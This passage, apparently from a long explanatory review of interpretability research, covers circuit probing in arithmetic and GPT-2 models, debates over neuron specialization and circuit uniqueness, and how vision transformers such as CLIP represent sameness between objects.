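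Circuit probing accuracy for a² rises throughout training and passes 90% before epoch 10,000, so the circuit is largely in place before its effect shows in the network's answers. Neel Nanda and colleagues had found the same pattern on a similar task by working out the network's whole algorithm, whereas circuit probing needed only a guess at one variable. Linear probes, by contrast, read a² almost perfectly from near the start of training, when the network still answered few new pairs correctly.

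As a check, Lepori and colleagues also looked for b², which this task never requires. Linear and nonlinear probes scored 100%. Circuit probing scored 54.9%, close to the baseline of about 50% expected if the attention block only passed along which number b is. Every square except zero has two roots mod 113. For example, 2² is 4, and 111² is 12,321, which also leaves a remainder of 4. The classifier gets one example per square. If its example for 4 comes from b = 2, it will be right whenever b is 2 and usually wrong whenever b is 111. It can therefore match 57 of the 113 numbers.

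The same baseline makes the 99% for a² in the first experiment more impressive, because the outputs for 2 and 111 must have pointed in nearly the same direction. It also helps explain why linear probes succeed so easily. The network's vectors have 128 dimensions, enough for all 113 numbers to have independent directions, and a linear probe can then assign them any labels.

Amnesic probing fails for a related reason. Erasing all linear information about b² also erases b, which the network needs. The method therefore wrongly implies that the network uses b² throughout training, though the effect shrinks by the end. It also implies that a² matters from the start, before the circuit exists. However, ablating the supposed b² circuit ruined the network too. Lepori and colleagues reply that this circuit had already failed the classification test, so its ablation shouldn't be expected to mean anything.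 That is fair, but it means an ablation result counts only if the circuit has first passed that test.

The failure to find b² is also evidence that the search cannot construct arbitrary variables just by choosing which neurons to delete. The loss alone does not explain the method's success either, because linear probes trained with the same loss generally did poorly.

### Number agreement in GPT-2

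The fourth experiment uses GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, language models from 2019. Lepori and colleagues gave them the beginnings of sentences with one distracting noun, such as "the authors behind the assistants", and looked for a circuit that computes, at the last word, whether the subject is singular or plural. They then ablated the circuit and checked whether the model still preferred "are" to "is". They did the same for reflexive pronouns, comparing "themselves" with "himself" and with "herself". As a control, they ablated five random subnetworks with the same number of neurons, drawn from outside the circuit.

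In GPT-2 Small, ablating the circuit in layer 6's attention block hurt performance the most, for both verbs and pronouns. It also hurt performance on sentences with two distracting nouns, which the search had not used, while ablating random subnetworks did not. After "The surgeons behind the dancer", the ablated model still predicted plausible next words, but "are" dropped out of the top fifteen and "is" entered. Circuits in most other attention blocks could also separate singular from plural, but removing them had less effect. Many blocks therefore seem to compute grammatical number, with the model's choice of verb depending mainly on one of them.

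Lepori and colleagues also observed that MLP blocks separate the two numbers better after layer 6, and inferred that the information reaches the last word only at that layer. But their linear probes recover the number almost perfectly from early layers onward, which makes this inference doubtful. Layer 6 may instead convert information that is already present into a form that later blocks respond to.

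A further test located where GPT-2 Small computes whether a noun is singular or plural. In phrases such as "the farmer near the parents", the researchers searched for a circuit that computes the number of the second noun. When they ablated the circuit they found in the first layer's MLP block, the model's accuracy at making the verb agree with the *first* noun, the subject, fell almost to chance. This is good evidence of a general number detector, because the search never involved the subject.

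### Neurons with other jobs

Ablation shows what happens without a variable only if the deleted neurons do nothing except compute it. Lepori and colleagues admit that this condition is unlikely to hold completely. They reply that the size penalty keeps circuits small, and that earlier work suggests small circuits may be surprisingly specialized. This argument is stronger for the language experiments than for the first arithmetic experiment, where each circuit took up more than half of the parameters.

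Research from late 2026 makes the assumption more plausible than it seemed in 2023. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. A pole is a neuron's positive or negative activation, taken separately. Cammarata calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and says the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

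One of their examples is a neuron that promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron has the same function in both topics, which is enough for ablation to isolate that function. If a neuron only signals "plural", deleting it removes only that variable, even if the model uses it for both verbs and pronouns.

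Other researchers dispute how simple the overall picture is. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs at each token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. The study has not yet tested the 90% estimate.

A larger problem is that all this evidence concerns MLP neurons, while circuit probing's main result in GPT-2 concerns an attention block. An MLP block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, but an attention block has no such step for the columns of its matrices, so there is less reason to expect each column to have a single role than each neuron. The new findings so far support the number detector in the first MLP block more than the agreement circuit in layer 6.

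Even with perfectly specialized neurons, worse performance after ablation shows only that a circuit matters, not what it does. In an example Hu and colleagues give, briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches stops them from singing properly by disrupting other regions, but the birds recover after a permanent lesion. Comparison with random subnetworks helps rule out general damage in GPT-2. Because the verb and pronoun circuits in layer 6 hardly overlap, a stricter control would be to delete the pronoun circuit and test whether performance on verbs drops.

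### When the search finds nothing

In GPT-2 Medium, the method found a pronoun circuit in layer 7 but no circuit whose removal substantially damaged subject-verb agreement. Removal caused only small drops in performance, at the attention blocks of layers 7 and 18. Lepori and colleagues suggest that several blocks may compute the subject's number redundantly, so that deleting one copy changes little. They accept that circuit probing can give evidence that a model performs a computation but cannot yet show that the model doesn't perform it.

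A later study of a larger model makes redundancy a reasonable guess. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B by scoring the MLP neurons of every layer together. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb. Keeping only a circuit of about 200 neurons preserved the behavior almost perfectly, and removing that circuit almost eliminated it. A search that examines one block at a time could miss a circuit spread over many layers like this. Running Arora, Wu and colleagues' method on GPT-2 Medium would show whether that happened.

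Hu and colleagues cite evidence that when attention heads are deleted, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies between inputs. A weak ablation effect may therefore understate how much the intact model relied on the ablated circuit.

### Combining circuits

Circuit probing can remove a variable but cannot change its value from, say, singular to plural, because Lepori and colleagues did not know how several circuits in one block combine into the single vector that the block adds to the residual stream.

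Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, studied a related question by merging circuits for whole tasks. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on ten operations on strings, then used continuous sparsification to find which activations each operation needs. They tested the method on small transformers they had built with known circuits, and it recovered every neuron.

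They then combined pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that either circuit kept. Neither the circuit for "repeat" (ABC becomes ABCABC) nor the one for "reverse" (CBA) could perform "echo" (ABCC), but the combined circuit did so with 78% accuracy. The combination of "swap" and "reverse" reached 33% on "shift", which moves the first symbol to the end. Combining circuits often reduced accuracy on their original tasks. For example, the "reverse" circuit's accuracy on its own task fell from 96% to 45% after it was combined with "swap".

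The 78% is striking, but echoing a string is not a combination of repeating and reversing it. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the merger may shift the activations toward a task the full model can already do, and the model had been trained on "echo". The result shows that circuits can overlap in useful ways, though it does not yet explain how two intermediate variables combine within a block.

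### More than one correct circuit

A network may also contain several circuits that pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different subsets of this network computed XOR perfectly on their own. The researchers also tested two candidate algorithms, and both matched the network's internal states perfectly under intervention.

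*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls non-uniqueness "strong" when two circuits reproduce a behavior equally well but share few connections. If this holds in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, the circuit that Lepori and colleagues found is one of several possible answers to where the model computes number. Repeating the search and comparing the results would help. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this in larger models, extracting a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task and keeping the components that recur.

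The conclusion that the model uses squares rather than sums is more secure. The tests in that experiment could have supported both algorithms, as they did for XOR, but they supported only the one that uses squares. A third algorithm that also uses squares remains possible. Evidence about subject-verb agreement likewise suggests that a variable can be easier to identify than its exact circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that circuits are not unique, but it also describes a finding that Gemma 2B uses highly consistent circuits for agreement in English and Spanish, and that the same direction in its activations represents the subject's number in both languages.

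## How vision transformers represent same and different

The language experiments looked for variables that describe a single thing, such as whether a noun is plural. Sameness is a relation between two things, and it is *abstract* because it can hold whatever their shape or color. Two blue triangles are the same, and so are two red circles, although the pairs share neither shape nor color. Matthew Ricci, a machine-learning researcher at Brown, told Quanta Magazine that whether two things are the same is the simplest question about an image that "has nothing to do with its features". Lepori's third study examined how vision transformers detect this relation.

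### Why sameness seemed hard

In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet50, on 23 visual puzzles. The networks learned many of the puzzles about spatial relations, such as whether shapes touch, but did worse on those about sameness. On the hardest puzzle, people needed about six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million.

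These puzzles used different images for the two kinds of question, so Kim and colleagues then made a set of images that could be used for both. Each contained two small random patterns. The networks easily learned to tell whether the patterns lay side by side or one above the other. Learning to tell whether they were identical became harder as the image grew, and with images more than 60 pixels wide, over half of the training runs never got past chance. Making the patterns larger did not make the task harder in this way, even though it allowed many more possible patterns. Kim and colleagues inferred that the networks stored a template for each arrangement of the two patterns, so a larger image needed more templates.

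The difficulty almost disappeared when Kim and colleagues put each object in a separate image and ran a copy of the network on each before comparing them. So the hard part was keeping the objects apart, rather than comparing them. They suggested that brains do this with feedback processes such as attention and working memory, which these networks lack.

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) point out in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that some researchers read the result more broadly, as showing that networks without feedback cannot learn sameness at all. Puebla and Bowers (2022) raised a narrower concern, finding that networks that could judge sameness in one family of images did much worse on another. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) later reported success with meta-learning, which trains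 a network on many small tasks so that it learns new ones quickly.

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) had already got much better results by starting from pretrained networks. Their best network was a vision transformer from CLIP, a system trained to match 400 million images with their captions. They trained it further ("fine-tuned" it) on pairs of squiggles, then tested it on handwritten characters, colored shapes and photographs of objects. Its median accuracy was between 97% and 99%.

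The images used for fine-tuning strongly affected what the model learned. After fine-tuning on photographs, it scored only 50% on squiggles, which is chance. After fine-tuning on colored shapes, it labeled objects that matched in color and texture but not in shape as "same" 89% of the time, compared with only 2% after fine-tuning on plain gray shapes. A high score on one kind of image therefore does not show what the model is comparing.

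### Two tasks and six models

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied the internal workings of vision transformers in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, a NeurIPS paper written with Wai Keen Vong and Brenden Lake of New York University. They used two tasks. In *discrimination*, an image contains two objects, and the answer is "same" if they match in both shape and color. In *relational match-to-sample*, an image contains two pairs of objects, and the answer is "same" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. The model must therefore judge each pair and then compare the judgments, which many animals and children under six find difficult.

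Each object has one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colors, which makes 256 possible objects. The researchers added random noise to the colors, so even matching objects differ pixel by pixel. They aligned the objects with the model's image patches so that each fits inside one patch or a block of four. This way, they always know which tokens belong to which object.

They fine-tuned five pretrained models on 6,400 images per task and trained a sixth from scratch. DINO and DINOv2 learn from altered views of the same image, as SimCLR does, and the masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by filling in hidden patches. The table gives accuracy on new images, where random guessing would give 50%. The realistic images are computer-generated scenes with two objects on a table. The models saw these images only after fine-tuning on discrimination. The last column refers to the attention patterns described below.

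| Pretraining | Images (millions) | Discrimination | Match-to-sample | Realistic images | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% | Yes |
| DINOv2 | 142 | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% | Yes |
| ImageNet labels | 14.2 | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% | Loosely |
| DINO | 1.28 | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% | No |
| MAE | 1.28 | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% | No |
| None | – | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% | No |

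### From one object to two

The main model is CLIP ViT-B/16, which has twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11. For each attention head, Lepori and colleagues measured the share of attention from an object's patches that goes outside the object, averaged over 1,000 images. In the first six layers, attention in most heads stays within the object, and this pattern peaks at layer 3. Attention to the other object in the pair peaks at layer 6 in discrimination and layer 5 in match-to-sample. In match-to-sample, attention between the two pairs peaks next, as one would expect if the model classifies each pair as same or different before comparing the pairs.

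After layer 6, nearly all attention from the objects goes to the blank background, where the model may be storing its results. Lepori and colleagues call the early layers the *perceptual stage* and the later ones the *relational stage*. On the realistic images, CLIP's peaks occur at the same layers, so they do not depend on neatly aligned objects.

Attention patterns show where information could move, but not what it is or whether the model uses it. To find out, the researchers altered the information directly.

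### Swapping one color

Distributed alignment search (DAS) tests whether part of a vector carries a particular variable. Suppose the base image contains an orange cross and a brown cross, which the model correctly calls "different". If the orange cross were brown, the answer should be "same". The researchers take a second image, the source, which contains a brown object and whose correct answer is also "different". They run the model on the source and save the residual stream at the brown object's patches in one layer. They then run the model on the base image, pause at that layer, and change the orange cross's vector to

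new = Rᵀ[(1 − m) × (R · base) + m × (R · source)]

Here R is a rotation, which expresses the vector in new coordinates, and m is a binary mask that selects which coordinates to take from the source. Rᵀ rotates the result back. If the model then finishes its computation and outputs "same", the selected coordinates have carried over the color while leaving the shapes matching. Copying the source's overall answer would not produce this output, because that answer is "different".

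The researchers keep the model frozen and fit R and the mask m by gradient descent, using continuous sparsification for m. They fit both on 2,000 pairs of images and test them on others. When an object covers four patches, they shuffle the source patches during fitting, so each patch has to encode the color of the whole object.

Using this method, Lepori and colleagues found separate subspaces for shape and color in CLIP's early layers, on both tasks. This representation is *disentangled*, since one property can change without the other. From layer 5 on, swaps did no better than chance. DINOv2 gave similar results, while the other models showed weaker separation. As a control, the researchers copied from the wrong object in the source image, which changed the answers no more often than chance. The early layers therefore seem to hold each object's color and shape at its own patches.

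### Could the search create what it finds?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can give the expected answer without finding a variable that the model normally uses. For example, a vector might have two coordinates. The first differs between inputs, but no later layer uses it. The second could change the answer but is zero for every input. If the source is (1, 0) and the base is (0, 0), replacing the base's component along the diagonal with the source's gives (0.5, 0.5), so the second coordinate is now nonzero even though it was zero in both inputs.

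Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the developers of DAS, disagreed that such cases are illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they worked through a small example in which Makelov and colleagues consider a direction correct but their own test counts against it. They also pointed out that the questionable swaps in a real language model produced the predicted answer at most 4.2% of the time. The dispute matters less for the vision experiments because Lepori and colleagues made their swaps in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think swaps are less prone to the problem.

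A more general objection concerns the rotation R. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the search may use any reversible function in place of R, then under fairly weak assumptions it can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. They tested this on a task with the same structure as match-to-sample, in which a network decides whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal. With a flexible enough function, over 80% of swaps succeeded even in a network with random weights. In a language task, linear maps came close to perfect only after the model was trained.

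The positive result for CLIP remains informative because R is linear. The negative results are harder to interpret, because DINO or MAE might separate shape and color in a nonlinear form that a rotation cannot isolate. Even a rotation could overfit, since CLIP's vectors have 768 dimensions, which gives R 294,528 adjustable parameters, many more than the number of image pairs used to fit it. The new test pairs and the wrong-object control make overfitting an unlikely explanation, and the weaker results for the model trained from scratch suggest that the search cannot find clean subspaces in just any network. Running the search on CLIP's architecture with random weights would be a useful further check.

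### How abstract is the comparison?

If the model's comparison were completely abstract, it would work on any two vectors, as Marcus's rule "add -ing" works on any verb. Lepori and colleagues tested this by putting invented vectors into the shape or color subspace of both objects. For example, they replaced the colors of a red and a blue object with one invented color and checked whether the model's answer changed to "same".

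Vectors made by adding the representations of two known objects worked best, and averages of two worked less well. Vectors with each coordinate drawn from a realistic range had limited success, and completely random vectors did not work. All the methods did best in layers 2 and 3. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the comparison is "somewhat abstract", since it doesn't depend on memorizing particular objects.

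This is a fair description, though the failure on random vectors is weak evidence against abstraction. Later layers have only received vectors within a certain range, and a random vector may disrupt them for reasons unrelated to sameness. The researchers also put one identical random vector into all four patches of an object, whereas the added and averaged vectors varied from patch to patch. This difference probably explains little, because they found broadly similar results in CLIP ViT-B/32, where each object fits in one patch. The failure of the realistic-range vectors is more informative. They have plausible values in each coordinate but lack the usual correlations between coordinates, so the comparison seems to depend on those correlations.

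Match-to-sample allows a more direct test, because the task requires an intermediate judgment about each pair. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe to read this judgment and obtained one direction for "same" and one for "different". When they added the "different" direction to the vectors for a matching pair at layer 5, the model reliably behaved as if the pair differed. Adding the direction that already described the pair had little effect, so disturbing the vectors does not by itself explain the change.

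This is the best evidence in the study for an abstract relation, since the same direction works for pairs with different shapes and colors. But all the pairs came from the same 256 objects, so it is unclear whether the direction would work for photographs. In deeper layers, the probe still read the judgment almost perfectly, but adding the direction had little effect. This is another case where a model's activations contain a variable that the model may no longer use. The method also worked in DINOv2, but much less well in the models pretrained with DINO, MAE or ImageNet labels.

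### Do the stages help?

To test whether disentanglement matters for generalization, Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned the models again with each shape appearing in only two colors. Models whose representations of shape and color were easier to swap separately did better on familiar combinations, new combinations, and entirely new shapes and colors.

This correlation comes from only six models, or five for match-to-sample, where Lepori and colleagues left out the model trained from scratch because it performed at chance. The models with more disentangled representations had also generally seen more images in pretraining, which might improve generalization in other ways. Lepori and colleagues say the link with performance on new combinations is not very surprising, because their swap test also used some combinations missing from fine-tuning. A model that handles new combinations badly may fail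 both tests for that reason.

They then tried to induce the two stages in models trained from scratch, which is better evidence because it changes the proposed cause. A *disentanglement loss* trained the model to store shape in one half of its layer 3 vectors and color in the other half. A *pipeline loss* rewarded attention within objects in layers 3 to 5 and between the objects of a pair in layers 6 and 7. For match-to-sample, it also rewarded attention between pairs in layers 8 and 9.

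| Task | Added loss | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | None | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Discrimination | Disentanglement | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Discrimination | Pipeline | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Match-to-sample | None | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Match-to-sample | Disentanglement | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Match-to-sample | Pipeline | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Match-to-sample | Both | 94.1% | 77.4% |

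Either loss alone was enough for discrimination, but match-to-sample needed both. With only the pipeline loss, the match-to-sample model reached 66.1% accuracy on its training images but stayed at chance on new ones, so it had only memorized some of the training images. (For the last row of the table, an appendix gives 91.4% rather than 94.1%.)

Lepori and colleagues also tested parts of the pipeline loss separately. The disentanglement loss combined with the reward for attention between the objects of a pair was enough to reach 85.6% on match-to-sample. Dropping the reward for attention within objects lowered accuracy only from 91.4% to 87.7%. Separate representations of shape and color therefore seem to matter more than the early attention pattern that first suggested a perceptual stage.

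Both losses also give the model information that ordinary training does not. The disentanglement loss uses labels for every object's shape and color, and the pipeline loss uses the objects' locations. Some of the improvement may come from this extra information. One could test this by training a model to predict shape and color from the whole vector, without requiring it to separate them.

A pretrained network can do well without clear stages. MAE lacks them but beats the ImageNet model, which loosely has them, on both tasks. Having the stages doesn't guarantee good performance either, since DINOv2 shows them on the realistic images and still scores 48%. The two-stage account describes how CLIP and DINOv2 solve these tasks, but other solutions exist. The training experiment shows that encouraging a two-stage solution can help.

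Lepori and colleagues suggest that the amount of pretraining data, rather than the training method, produces the stages. The two models with the clearest stages were pretrained on by far the most images, but they also differ from the others in their training methods and the kinds of images used. Pretraining one kind of model on increasing amounts of data would test the idea.

### Telling objects apart in ordinary images

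Aligned objects on a white background make it easy to tell which patches belong together. In a photograph, a model first has to work this out, a problem known as *object binding*. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict from two patches' vectors whether the patches belong to the same object. Always answering "no" would be right 72.6% of the time. The best probe reached 90.2% accuracy on DINOv2-Large, 82.9% on CLIP and only 76.3% on MAE.

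Kim and colleagues argued that networks struggled with sameness because they could not separate objects. Pretraining seems to provide some of that separation without any special mechanism or feedback, but separation is not enough for judging sameness. Even the smaller DINOv2-Base scored 87.5% on binding, above CLIP, yet CLIP was the only model to succeed on realistic images in Lepori and colleagues' experiments.

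Li and colleagues also took the part of each patch's vector that carries binding information in DINOv2-Large and shuffled it across patches. A standard measure of how well the model outlined individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. They do not regard this as proof that binding improves performance, partly because the result depends on their assumption that the probe cleanly separates binding from other features. They also note that vision-language models still have trouble distinguishing several objects that share features.

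Vision transformers may have particular trouble with similar objects. In a test image with three red cars, two of them identical, the middle layers of DINOv2 separated the cars, but later layers increasingly grouped them. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the binding signal in DINO and CLIP models weakens as two patches of the same object get farther apart, and that it separates objects of the same class less reliably than objects of different classes. A model has to keep two matching objects apart to compare them, so sameness could be harder to judge in photographs than in Lepori and colleagues' images.
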